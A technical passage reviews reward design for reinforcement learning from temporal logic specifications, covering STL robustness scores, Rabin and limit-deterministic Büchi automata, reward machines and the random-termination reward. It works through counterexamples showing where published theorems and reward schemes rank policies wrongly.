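The exact minimum and maximum also hinder gradient-based methods, because only the most critical moment affects the score. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, therefore used smooth approximations of both, so that every moment has some influence. The approximation error has a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of terms.

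However, the sign of the smoothed score no longer reliably shows whether a run satisfies the formula. With 200 time steps and β = 9, the values in Li and colleagues' experiments, a smooth maximum can be too high by 0.59. A vehicle that stays 0.5 units outside its goal for the whole run could therefore score +0.09 for "eventually reach the goal". Li and colleagues also state that smoothing leaves the best runs unchanged once β is large enough, but this fails when runs tie under the exact score. At any β, the smooth maximum gives a higher score for two steps at the centre of the goal than for one, while the exact maximum scores them equally.

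Their smoothed score for the first test task contains a separate mistake. The vehicle has to reach the goal at some point and always avoid an obstacle, but the simplified expression takes a smooth minimum over all time steps for both parts. It therefore rewards the vehicle for being in the goal the whole time. This also encourages the vehicle to move towards the goal, and the learned runs satisfied the original formula, so training did not reveal the error.

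### A higher average with more violations

Even the exact score can favour the wrong policy when outcomes are random. Suppose policy A scores +0.1 in every run, while policy B scores +1.0 in 80% of runs and −0.5 in the rest. B's average is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so a learner that maximises the expected score chooses B, even though B violates the formula in 20% of runs and A never does.

Deeper violations would lower B's average, but A would have the higher average only if B's failing runs scored below −3.5. For "always keep 1 metre away", no run can score below −1, because distances are never negative, so B would have the higher average even if every failing run ended in a collision.

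This problem does not arise in a deterministic system. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds its reward from robustness scores, proves that if almost every starting state allows a run with a positive score, a policy with the highest expected return satisfies the specification with probability one. In random environments, the average score gives only a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction. Because violating runs score at most zero, that probability is at least the average score divided by the highest possible score. If the highest possible score is 1, the bound is 70% for B and 10% for A.

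A designer can make the reward faithful again by setting it to 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise, since the expected reward is then the satisfaction probability, but the learner no longer gets partial credit for near misses. Aksaray and colleagues compared training for robustness with training for satisfaction on a task in which an agent had to keep alternating between two regions. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained for robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of test runs, and the one trained for satisfaction did so in 73.2%. They attribute the gap to partial credit. No policy can satisfy a formula more often than the best policy for satisfaction, so the comparison concerns the speed of learning. Their learning rate also fell below 1% after 90 episodes, and the sum of the rates is finite, which violates one of Watkins and Dayan's conditions for convergence.

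The satisfaction probability also has a limitation, because it counts a run that barely satisfies the formula the same as one that satisfies it by a wide margin. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) proposes applying risk measures to the robustness score instead of taking its average. One such measure is the average score over the worst fifth of runs, which is +0.1 for A and −0.5 for B.

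### Adding up scores step by step

A formula's robustness score applies to a whole run, but most learning algorithms add up rewards from single steps. The final score may still be undetermined before the run ends, and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain it. Giving an intermediate score as the reward at every step provides the learner with more feedback, but the sum of those scores is a different quantity from the formula's score for the whole run.

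The step rewards of Aksaray and colleagues have this fault. In their version for satisfaction, an "always" formula gives a penalty of 1 for each violating step and almost none for the others. Suppose each run has 11 steps. Policy C violates the formula at exactly one step in every run, for a penalty of 1. Policy D satisfies it in nine runs out of ten and violates it at all 11 steps in the tenth, for an average penalty of 1.1. Learning therefore favors C, even though C never satisfies the formula.

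A theorem by Aksaray and colleagues should exclude this, because it limits the loss in satisfaction probability to log(11)/β, which is 0.05 for their β of 50. The loss here is 0.9. Their proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of the sum, because the logarithm is an increasing function. That is true when each policy always produces the same run, but not for averages over random runs.

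### Reward machines with clocks

Some repairs shorten the history that the learner must store. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) does this with a few extra variables, but the method works only for formulas with limited nesting. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) drop the robustness score as a reward, partly because maximising its average can favour policies that often violate the formula. They instead build a reward machine with clocks that covers all of STL.

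In their example, a robot must eventually reach a target zone and from then on return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each departure splits the machine into two copies. One checks for later departures, and the other starts a clock to time the return. The timing copy moves to an accepting state if the robot returns in time and to a rejecting state otherwise. The learner's state includes the copies and their clocks. Each copy has a weight, which a split divides equally, and the reward at every step is a constant r times the total weight in accepting states. The method accounts for margins by adding imaginary measurement noise. For example, a robot 0.1 units inside the zone counts as inside with probability 0.6, so staying well inside brings more reward.

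Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability one. A return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, so the theorem does not apply to a robot that must first travel to a target, because it receives less until it arrives. Both formulas in the experiments involve such travel.

They describe a return below 1 as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but averaging over copies makes this bound invalid. Suppose that, without the imaginary noise, the robot leaves the zone once, returns too late and then stays. Half the weight is lost, while the other half earns rewards forever. This run violates the formula, yet its return is at least about 0.5. That is more than a policy can earn if it satisfies the formula in 40% of runs and gets nothing in the others.

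The experimental results are better than the theory. The experiments used five simulated environments, a cart with a pole and four robot arms or hands. The easier formula required the system to visit a zone on the right and then one on the left without going too far out. The harder one also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The reward machine led to satisfaction rates of 1 on the easier formula and close to 1 on the harder one. The baselines, which stored up to 500 past observations or used a recurrent network, matched it on the easier formula in only one environment and did much worse on the harder one. But they also received a different reward, a robustness score at every step, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of better memory from that of a better reward. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, whereas the theory calls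 for different factors in accepting and non-accepting states.

### Softened automaton rewards

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, kept ordinary LTL and made its automaton smooth. They avoided STL scores because these can depend on the full history of a run. For a simulated four-legged robot with 37 state variables and runs of 1,024 steps, that history has almost 38,000 entries.

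Bozkurt and colleagues started from a reward for visits to accepting states, which gives a learner little guidance. In one example, a car at 10 metres per second must stop in a parking area without entering the grass beyond it. Any deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² succeeds and any other fails, so a small change in braking usually has little effect on the return. They replaced each yes-or-no label with a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the margin by which the label's inequality holds. The automaton is then in a mixture of states, and the reward is proportional to the weight on accepting ones. A differentiable simulator, which computes how each action affects later states, can supply the gradient of the return.

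In tests on a cart-pole system and three robots with legs, two gradient-based algorithms learned faster and reached higher returns than the standard algorithms PPO and SAC. On the cart-pole, their returns exceeded 0.8 within 20 million steps, while SAC learned nothing useful in 100 million. The gradient-based algorithms needed softened rewards to gain this advantage, and with the original hard rewards they mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. The reported figures are softened returns, which Bozkurt and colleagues use as a stand-in for satisfaction probabilities.

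The stand-in can be very inaccurate. Suppose a robot stops 7 centimetres short of its goal and stays there, with g measured in centimetres, as in the paper. The softened label gives it a 0.09% chance of being in the goal at each step. The automaton records arrivals, so these chances accumulate, and after 1,000 steps 60% of the weight is on "arrived".

The paper bounds the difference between hard and softened returns. For a single label that is correct with probability 0.999 and a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting states, the bound is 0.09. The proof applies the 0.99 discount factor at every step, but the method uses a factor much closer to 1 in non-accepting states. If that factor is 0.9999, a robot that never arrives earns a softened return of about 0.97 over an endless run, while its hard return is zero.

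If label probabilities were exactly 0 or 1 outside a narrow band around the threshold, this accumulation would stop for any robot that stays outside the band. Bozkurt and colleagues note that correctness requires such values and rely on numerical rounding to produce them far from the threshold. They suggest that a clipped straight line would be better, and Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai used clipped functions in their reward machines a year later.

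## Rewards copied from an automaton's acceptance condition

An automaton that monitors a specification marks which transitions count towards or against acceptance. A designer can copy the reward from those marks, rewarding the learner for good transitions and penalising it for bad ones. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) proposed this scheme and offered a proof that it works whenever some policy satisfies the specification with probability one. Four years later, Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with two environments of four cells each.

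### Rabin pairs

The warehouse automaton uses Büchi acceptance and is deterministic, so each label leads from the current state to exactly one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular objective. F G station is one they cannot express, so a Büchi automaton for it needs a nondeterministic choice of when the robot starts staying at the station for good.

Rabin acceptance makes the guess unnecessary. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), where Bᵢ is a set of bad transitions and Gᵢ a set of good ones. It accepts a run r if, for at least one pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often:

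$$\exists i:\quad \inf(r)\cap G_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{ and }\ \inf(r)\cap B_i=\emptyset$$

Here inf(r) is the set of transitions that occur infinitely often in r. The task F G station needs only one pair, in which every step at the station is good and every step elsewhere is bad. The warehouse task also needs only one pair, in which the good transitions are the accepting ones and the bad set is empty. A task with alternatives, such as "settle in one of two parking bays", can need a pair for each alternative.

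### The 2014 scheme

Sadigh and colleagues translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and build its product with the environment. They then pick one of the automaton's pairs and give the learner a positive reward w_G for visiting the pair's good set, a negative reward w_B for visiting its bad set and zero otherwise. (They attach the sets to states instead of transitions, which makes no difference to what follows.) Each pair needs its own training run, so an automaton with three pairs yields three policies. The engineer then works out which states each policy can remain in forever, and uses these to determine whether the policy satisfies the formula with probability one.

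The theorem applies when at least one policy satisfies the formula with probability one. According to the theorem, there is then an acceptance pair, a discount factor below one and a finite penalty for which every reward-maximising policy also satisfies the formula with probability one, and this still holds if the discount factor or penalty is larger. For tasks where the highest achievable probability is below one, Sadigh and colleagues only conjectured that maximising suitable rewards would also maximise that probability.

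They tested the scheme on a grid of 25 cells and on a simulated road network with two sets of traffic lights. In the grid, the agent had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. With rewards of 500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98, it learned a satisfying policy in 600 trials. The traffic controller, whose product had 11,840 states, often satisfied its formula in simulation. Both automata had a single acceptance pair, so neither test could show the problems that arise with two pairs.

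### Two parking bays

The first counterexample is a square of four cells. The cell names here are added for readability.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Start | East bay |
| **Bottom** | South bay | Pit |

In each cell, the robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The specification is (F G east ∨ F G south) ∧ G ¬pit, so the robot must settle in either bay and never enter the pit. The robot can satisfy this with probability one by going once and then resting forever in the bay where it lands.

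The Rabin automaton has one pair for each bay. Suppose the engineer trains with the pair for the east bay. Every step outside that bay is then bad, including rest in the south bay. A robot that lands in the south bay has already done what the specification requires, but it incurs a penalty at every step until it leaves. When it goes, it falls into the pit with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p, from where it can try again. Its chance x of ending up in the east bay therefore satisfies

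$$x = p+(1-p)^2x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}$$

The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2, both values are 2/3. This is the worst case for an engineer who trains with both pairs and keeps the better policy, because at any other p one value is higher than 2/3. A larger penalty does not help, because the robot already incurs it at every step in the "wrong" bay, so the pit is no worse.

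The proof wrongly exchanges two quantifiers. By definition, a policy satisfies the formula with probability one if almost every run satisfies some pair, and different runs may satisfy different pairs. Sadigh and colleagues instead state that a single pair works for all runs, and they omit the proof of this claim because it "readily follows". In the square, half the runs of the best policy satisfy one pair and half satisfy the other.

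The engineer's final check would show that neither learned policy succeeds with probability one. But an engineer who trusts the theorem would conclude either that no policy does or that the discount factor and the penalty were still too small.

### Why better numbers are not enough

In general, designers cannot combine all the pairs in one reward, however carefully they choose the numbers. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that, for some Rabin automata, no reward that depends only on the automaton's current transition ranks policies by their satisfaction probability. The result covers discounted, average and total reward, and it holds even if the designer tunes the reward's parameters to the environment.

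A robot with two chargers shows why. On each trip it leaves the hall, visits charger A or charger B, and returns. The specification requires that from some point on it use only one of them. A Rabin automaton can monitor this without storing which charger the robot used last, because visits to A count as good and visits to B as bad in one pair, and the reverse holds in the other. The automaton is in the same state whenever the robot is back in the hall, so every trip to A earns the same reward a, and every trip to B earns the same reward b.

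No choice of the rewards a and b makes alternating between the chargers earn less than both of the policies that satisfy the specification. If a is larger than b, alternating earns more than always using B. In a building where A opens only after a trip to B, the policy with the highest reward therefore alternates forever and violates the specification. If b is larger, the same happens with the chargers swapped. If a and b are equal, alternating earns as much as always using one charger.

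*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) avoids the problem by giving the learner extra memory. It adds the index of a Rabin pair to the learner's state, so that choosing the pair becomes part of the policy. The number of states grows only in proportion to the number of pairs. The robot in the square can then rest in whichever bay it reaches and select the matching pair.

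Another solution is to return to Büchi automata and limit how much they guess. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton makes its guesses before any accepting transition and is deterministic from then on. The controller makes each guess as an extra action. In the square, the robot can move first and then guess the bay in which it has landed. Hahn and colleagues used this approach in 2018, and most later work has done the same. It removes the need to choose a pair before training, but it doesn't fix the other fault of the 2014 scheme.

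### A gamble taken once

The second counterexample needs only one pair, with an empty bad set. The specification has the same form as the warehouse task, G ¬b ∧ G F g, so the robot must avoid one kind of cell and keep visiting another. In the version that Hahn and colleagues used for later experiments, the robot chooses between two policies. With probability 0.9, the risky policy produces an accepting transition at every step; otherwise, the robot fails the specification. The safe policy always produces an accepting transition at every second step. The safe policy is better because it satisfies the specification with probability 1 rather than 0.9.

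With a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the discounted returns are

$$\text{risky: }\frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}\qquad\qquad \text{safe: }\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

if the safe policy earns its first reward immediately. The risky return is higher whenever 0.9(1 + γ) exceeds 1, which is true for every discount factor above 1/9.

| Discount factor | Risky policy | Safe policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
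| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 50 | 1.79 |
| 0.999 | 900 | 500 | 1.80 |

According to the 2014 theorem, a discount factor close enough to one gives the right policy. Here, raising the discount factor makes the learner prefer the wrong policy by a wider margin. Maximizing average reward also favors the wrong policy, which earns 0.9 per step while the right one earns 0.5.

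Patience helped in the warehouse because the short way carries its risk on every trip, whereas the robot in the counterexample takes its risk only once. If the gamble succeeds, the robot collects reward at the higher rate forever, and a patient learner gives this more weight. For a one-time gamble, the average reward is in effect the probability of success times the frequency of accepting transitions. The robot will therefore accept any success probability above one half in exchange for twice the frequency.

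The error is that the reward measures how many accepting transitions a run contains, while satisfaction depends only on whether they ever stop.

A designer might try to correct this with a penalty. The automaton has no bad transitions to penalize, but in an equivalent automaton every step after a violation can count as bad. For a patient learner, any penalty above 4 per step then makes the safe policy better. If the gamble fails only once in 100 attempts, the penalty has to exceed 49, so its size again depends on probabilities that the learner does not know. If the failed gamble instead leaves the robot stuck behind a closed door, there are no bad steps to penalize, because the robot never reaches the station again but nothing forbidden happens. Steps away from the station cannot count as bad, because a robot that satisfies the specification also takes infinitely many of them.

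Sadigh and colleagues overlook the gamble in their proof because they compare the policies from a state that can come after the gamble is lost. They suppose that an optimal policy violates the specification, choose a state from which that policy takes no more good transitions, and argue that a satisfying policy would earn more from the same state. But no policy can earn anything after a lost gamble, and the satisfying policy succeeds because it never enters that state.

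### A constant reward and a constant discount factor

Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can be much smaller. For one of their robot tasks, the Büchi automaton has 5 states and the Rabin automaton 11. Their automaton can have several accepting sets, and an accepting run must visit each of them infinitely often. The scheme keeps a list of the sets still to be visited. Visiting a listed set earns a fixed reward r and removes that set from the list, and returning to it earns nothing until the robot has visited the others. A robot that must keep visiting A and B therefore cannot keep collecting rewards by staying at A.

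The discount factor is also constant, and Hasanbeig and colleagues state that a policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability. But the list does not remove the incentive to gamble. Suppose the robot must keep visiting A and B. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes the robot to a place where A and B are adjacent, so it earns r at every step. On the safe route, it earns r at every second step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return is again about 90r for the gamble and 50r for the safe route.

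Hasanbeig and colleagues had already answered criticism of this kind in the same paper. They wrote that their critics had overlooked that the algorithm learns in episodes and allows a discount factor of exactly one. This does not help with the gamble. Over an infinite run, both undiscounted returns are infinite, so they do not rank the policies. Over a 200-step episode, the risky policy earns more on average, 180r against 100r for the safe one. A longer treatment by the same group, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), also bases its reward on the accepting sets of such an automaton, and its certificates apply only to environments with finitely many states.

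In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues similarly warn that both the Rabin rewards and the first rewards based on limit-deterministic Büchi automata can lead a learner to miss a policy that succeeds with probability one, if the environment contains regions where a run can stay forever without being accepted. Their method uses a different discount factor at accepting states.

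Even so, Hahn and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a constant discount factor, while "not technically correct", usually works well. This is because the reward favors the wrong policy only if a riskier policy is also faster and its gain in speed outweighs the added risk. If the safest policy also produces accepting transitions most often, counting them still favors that policy. If the danger recurs on every lap, as in the warehouse, a discount factor near one is enough.

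Counting is also harmless under average reward if the robot can get from any state of the product to any other. A policy with the highest average then keeps earning rewards wherever it ends up, so it never stops taking accepting transitions. This condition fails if the specification says that something must never happen and a violation is possible, because the automaton cannot leave its failed state.

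Sometimes the reward produces a correct controller only because the learner does not maximise it. When Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on the gamble with a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the selected settings produced the safe policy because learning had not converged. Further training could have made the controller incorrect.

Counting visits helps when every policy is certain to fail eventually. In one of Hasanbeig and colleagues' tests, a robot had to serve two targets and a user while avoiding obstacles, but in one step out of five it took a random action instead of the intended one. It would eventually hit an obstacle under any policy, so every policy had a satisfaction probability of zero. A reward equal to that probability would therefore be the same for all policies, and the learner could not use it to choose between them. The constant reward still favours a policy that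 makes many visits before the robot fails, which Hasanbeig and colleagues call the "closest" to satisfaction.

### A patrol past a dangling wire

A designer who writes a reward machine by hand can make the same mistake without copying anything from an automaton. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* with a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire hangs across the path between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A through D and C to B and returning the same way. It can also try to fix the wire, but the attempt damages the robot beyond use with probability 1/5. If the repair succeeds, the robot can patrol in a circle from then on.

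The obvious reward machine pays 1 for each completed round. Suppose that all legs between neighbouring rooms are equally long and that the repair itself takes no time. The circle has four legs and the detour has six, so the average rewards per leg are

$$\text{fix the wire: }\frac{0.8}{4}=0.20\qquad\qquad\text{detour: }\frac{1}{6}\approx 0.17$$

The robot therefore tries to fix the wire, although the detour is certain to keep the patrol going. This risky policy is optimal at every discount factor. Its return is 1.2 times the detour's when the discount factor is close to 1, and the ratio is higher at lower discount factors. With a discount factor close to 1, the detour is better only if the risk of damage exceeds one third.

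As in the warehouse, the problem is not visible in the learning curve, because the robot completes more rounds per hour on average than a cautious robot would.

### Ranking the specification above the reward

The office patrol robot must keep patrolling, and faster patrols are better. A plain reward machine combines both requirements in one number. Hahn and colleagues proposed separating them with an omega-regular reward machine, a reward machine in which the designer also marks some transitions as accepting. The policy must first maximise the probability that accepting transitions occur infinitely often. Discounted reward then ranks only the policies that achieve this maximum.

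In the office, the designer marks the transitions that leave the state for a completed round. Fixing the wire then has a satisfaction probability of 0.8, so the detour is the better choice regardless of speed. The same separation is useful for preferences. The accepting transitions can require a robot to bring both mail and coffee to an office, while a small reward for fetching the mail first keeps the coffee hot. Hahn and colleagues also mention a boat-racing game in which an agent earns points for hitting targets but has no explicit incentive to finish. An accepting condition could require the agent to complete the race and leave the points as a secondary goal.

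An exactly optimal policy need not exist under this ordering. Suppose a robot chooses between a and b at every step, earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and must choose b infinitely often. If it chooses a for a long time and then b forever, it could always earn slightly more by switching one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that switches after 1,000 steps earns all but 0.004 of the maximum of 100. The learner therefore looks for a policy that has the best satisfaction probability and comes arbitrarily close to the best reward. A drawback for designers is that the policy may postpone the required behaviour for as long as the reward makes this worthwhile, because a specification about infinite runs sets no deadline.

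To make the objective learnable, Hahn and colleagues convert it into an ordinary sum of rewards over two phases. In the first phase, the robot collects the machine's rewards. After each step, it moves to the second phase with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor, so the chance of still being in the first phase shrinks at the same rate as a discounted reward. (The paper's formal definition swaps the two probabilities, but the caption of its diagram has them right.) In the second phase, the machine's rewards stop, and the robot can earn only a single bonus f, which it receives when a random draw at an accepting transition ends the run.

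The bonus f has to be large enough for the specification to take priority. Roughly, it must exceed the largest difference in discounted reward between two policies, divided by the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If the rewards differ by at most 2, a bonus above 10 is enough when the gap is 0.2, but a gap of 0.001 requires a bonus above 2,000. The definition ranks satisfaction strictly above reward, but in training the two are traded off at a rate set by f, as with a crash penalty, and the designer has to choose f without knowing the gap.

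Hahn and colleagues tested the method on nine problems with up to 1,254 product states. They used a bonus of 10 by default and raised it to 100 or 500 for some problems. In the office with the wire, Q-learning took 350,000 episodes and less than three minutes to learn a patrol that avoids the hazard. For each problem, they compared the learned values with exact values computed from the known model.

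*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) keeps the strict order but replaces discounted reward with average reward. In its example, the robot earns the maximum average of 1 only by staying forever in a state where it does not satisfy the specification. If it repeatedly stays there for k steps and then makes the required visit, it satisfies the specification with probability one and earns an average of k/(k + 2), which can be brought as close to 1 as desired by increasing k. Postponing all the visits to a final phase without reward, which could help under discounting, would reduce the average to zero, so the robot has to keep alternating between the two goals.

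The method adds one bit to the reward machine, and the robot receives the ordinary reward only while this bit is zero. An existing average-reward algorithm can then solve the combined problem. The construction applies when every state is reachable from every other and no finite stretch of bad behaviour can violate the specification. It therefore covers "keep returning to the station" but not "never enter the lane".

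## Ending the run at random: a reward that tracks the probability of success

Hahn and colleagues published a fix for the counting reward in 2018, in the same paper as the two counterexamples. The learner can earn only a single reward of 1, and each accepting transition has a small probability, 1 − ζ (zeta), of ending the run with that reward. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions eventually earns the reward, whether they occur at every step or every hundredth step. The method needs an automaton whose nondeterministic choices a controller can make without knowing the future. It also needs ζ to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment.

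### Guesses that a controller can make

The task F G station ("from some point on, stay at the station") shows how a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton works. In the first state, "waiting", labels have no effect and no transition is accepting. At any moment the controller may make the automaton jump to a second state, "committed". In that state, every step at the station is an accepting transition, and any step elsewhere leads to a failed state with no exit.

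In general, the states of such an automaton fall into an initial part and a final part. The final part contains all accepting transitions, and no transition leaves it. From each state in the final part, a label leads to at most one next state. Automata of this form can express every omega-regular objective. Recent definitions, such as the one in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025), make the guess a separate jump that reads no label. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) allows at most one jump per run. In the product, the jump changes the automaton state and leaves the robot where it is. A controller that jumps too early cannot undo the jump, but as Bozkurt and colleagues note, it can choose differently in the next training episode.

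Some automata require guesses that no controller can reliably make. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Its automaton accepts every sequence of the letters a and b, but it has to guess each letter in advance, and a wrong guess leads to rejection. If a fair coin produces the letters, every run satisfies the specification. Yet the chance of n correct guesses in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so the automaton accepts with probability zero. A learner rewarded through this automaton would therefore estimate its chance of success as zero.

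The probability that the controller's guesses lead to infinitely many accepting transitions can never exceed the probability that the run satisfies the specification, because every run with infinitely many accepting transitions satisfies it. An unsuitable automaton therefore makes the learner underestimate, never overestimate, the best achievable probability of success. An automaton is "good for MDPs" if the best achievable values of the two probabilities are equal in every finite environment.

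Limit-determinism alone does not ensure this. In the square with two parking bays, suppose the automaton requires the controller to name the bay before the robot's first move. The automaton still accepts exactly the right runs, and all its nondeterministic choices still come before the first accepting transition. But with p = 1/2, the robot can succeed with probability at most 2/3, the same loss that resulted from fixing a pair in advance in the Rabin scheme. The usual translations from LTL produce automata that let the controller wait until the robot has landed before naming the bay.

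However, a designer cannot assume that a Büchi automaton from a general-purpose translator is suitable. Hahn and colleagues ran one such translator on 1,000 random formulas. For 315 of them, it produced deterministic automata, which are always suitable. They showed that 115 of the other 685 automata are good for MDPs. Their test failed for 501 and ran out of time for 69, so it is unknown whether those 570 are suitable.

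Some suitable automata are also easier to learn with than others. Suppose the task is F G odd, and a number switches between odd and even many times before the robot can keep it odd. The usual three-state automaton permits the jump at any odd number, so a learner that explores at random nearly always jumps too early. A four-state automaton permits it only after two odd numbers in a row. With the same training settings, the learner reliably found the best policy only with the larger automaton. In another test, it succeeded with a 275-state automaton that offers at most two choices at a time, and failed with a 7-state automaton that offers more. Planning with a larger automaton still takes more computation, and *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025) presents a way to shrink these automata while keeping them suitable.

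### One payment at a random moment

With a suitable automaton, the reward works as follows:

1. The training program runs the environment and the automaton side by side.
2. At each accepting transition it makes a random draw. With probability 1 − ζ, the run ends and the learner receives 1.
3. With probability ζ, the run continues and the learner receives nothing.
4. All other transitions earn nothing.

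The training program makes the random draws, so the robot needs no change. The probability that a run gets past k accepting transitions without ending is ζᵏ. A run that contains exactly k accepting transitions therefore receives the reward with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and one that contains infinitely many receives it with probability one.

In the one-time gamble, the risky policy now earns 0.9 on average and the safe policy earns 1, regardless of the value of ζ or how often the accepting transitions occur.

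The warehouse also comes out right. Counting from the hall, a trip by the short way stays clear of the lane with probability 0.99 and then ends the run with probability 1 − ζ. The chance x that "always short" ever collects the payment satisfies

$$x=0.99\,\bigl(1-\zeta+\zeta x\bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{0.99\,(1-\zeta)}{1-0.99\,\zeta}$$

This is 0.91 at ζ = 0.9, 0.50 at 0.99 and 0.09 at 0.999. Taking the long way yields the reward with certainty at every ζ, so it is always the better choice. The obvious reward machine for the same building needed a discount factor above 0.99.

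### Why the payment approaches the satisfaction probability

The short way still earns some reward, although its satisfaction probability is zero. Hahn and colleagues prove that this error is limited and vanishes as ζ approaches 1.

The proof considers only policies that choose each action from the current product state alone, because some optimal policy has this form. Such a policy leaves no choices open, so the product becomes a finite Markov chain. Almost every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states, its final set, that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. If the final set contains an accepting transition, the run takes that transition infinitely often, so it satisfies the specification and receives the reward with probability 1. If the final set contains no accepting transition, the run fails the specification and can no longer receive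 the reward.

The payment is therefore misleading only when a run collects it on the way to a final set without accepting transitions. Let a be the policy's satisfaction probability, p its probability of collecting the payment, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters its final set. Each of these passing transitions ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so k of them do so with probability at most k(1 − ζ). On average, this gives

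$$a\;\le\;p\;\le\;a+(1-\zeta)\,f$$

In a finite chain f is finite, so p approaches a as ζ approaches 1.

To rank policies correctly, the error must be too small to reverse their order. There are finitely many policies of this kind, so there is a positive gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Let f_max be the largest f of any policy from any state. The reward is faithful if

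$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max}<\delta$$

A suboptimal policy has a satisfaction probability at least δ below the best. Its passing transitions add less than δ to its probability of collecting the reward, so it collects the reward less often than the best policy does.

If some policy satisfies the specification with probability one, every ζ between 0 and 1 works. That policy is certain to receive the reward of 1. Any policy that can fail has some chance of failing before a draw ends the run, so its expected reward is below 1. This is why ζ did not matter in the warehouse or gamble examples.

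### Twenty accepting transitions before failure

The threshold matters when no policy is certain to succeed. Suppose one policy always takes 20 accepting transitions and then fails permanently. Another policy succeeds with probability one half and otherwise fails at once. The first policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, but it receives the reward with probability 1 − ζ²⁰.

| ζ | Policy that always fails | Policy that succeeds half the time |
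|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

The right policy wins only if ζ exceeds about 0.966. The general condition is slightly stricter, since 20(1 − ζ) < 0.5 requires ζ above 0.975. The exact threshold rises to 0.9965 with 200 accepting transitions before failure, and to 0.99965 with 2,000. It also rises when the best policy is less likely to succeed. If that policy succeeds only one time in 20, ζ must exceed 0.9974 even with the original 20 transitions.

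The designer doesn't know how many accepting transitions precede a failure or how far apart the best two policies are, because both depend on the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal therefore object that nobody can certify a fixed ζ in advance. Training doesn't reveal that ζ is too low, just as it doesn't reveal an unfaithful penalty. For example, at ζ = 0.9, the learner's estimate for the policy that always fails settles at 0.88, which looks like a high probability of success.

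Choosing ζ extremely close to 1 also has a drawback, because the learner gets very little feedback. On average, a successful run passes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions before it receives the reward, or 10 transitions at ζ = 0.9 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. Even if every step of an 80-step episode is accepting, fewer than one episode in 100 ends with a reward at ζ = 0.9999.

Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of ζ in an environment with two long chains of states. The first chain consists of accepting transitions but ends in permanent failure. The second has no accepting transitions until its end, where they continue forever. In theory, every ζ ranks the second chain higher, because it succeeds with certainty. But if the failing chain has 20 accepting transitions, it earns the reward with probability 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, which a learner working from samples can hardly tell from 1. At low values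 of ζ, Q-learning rated both chains as equally good and the program picked between them at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of one half. As ζ increased, this probability jumped to one. The estimate for the failing chain kept falling and reached its true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999.

### Earlier rewards with the same ranking

In 2020, Hahn and colleagues derived two other rewards that rank policies in exactly the same way but give the learner feedback earlier.

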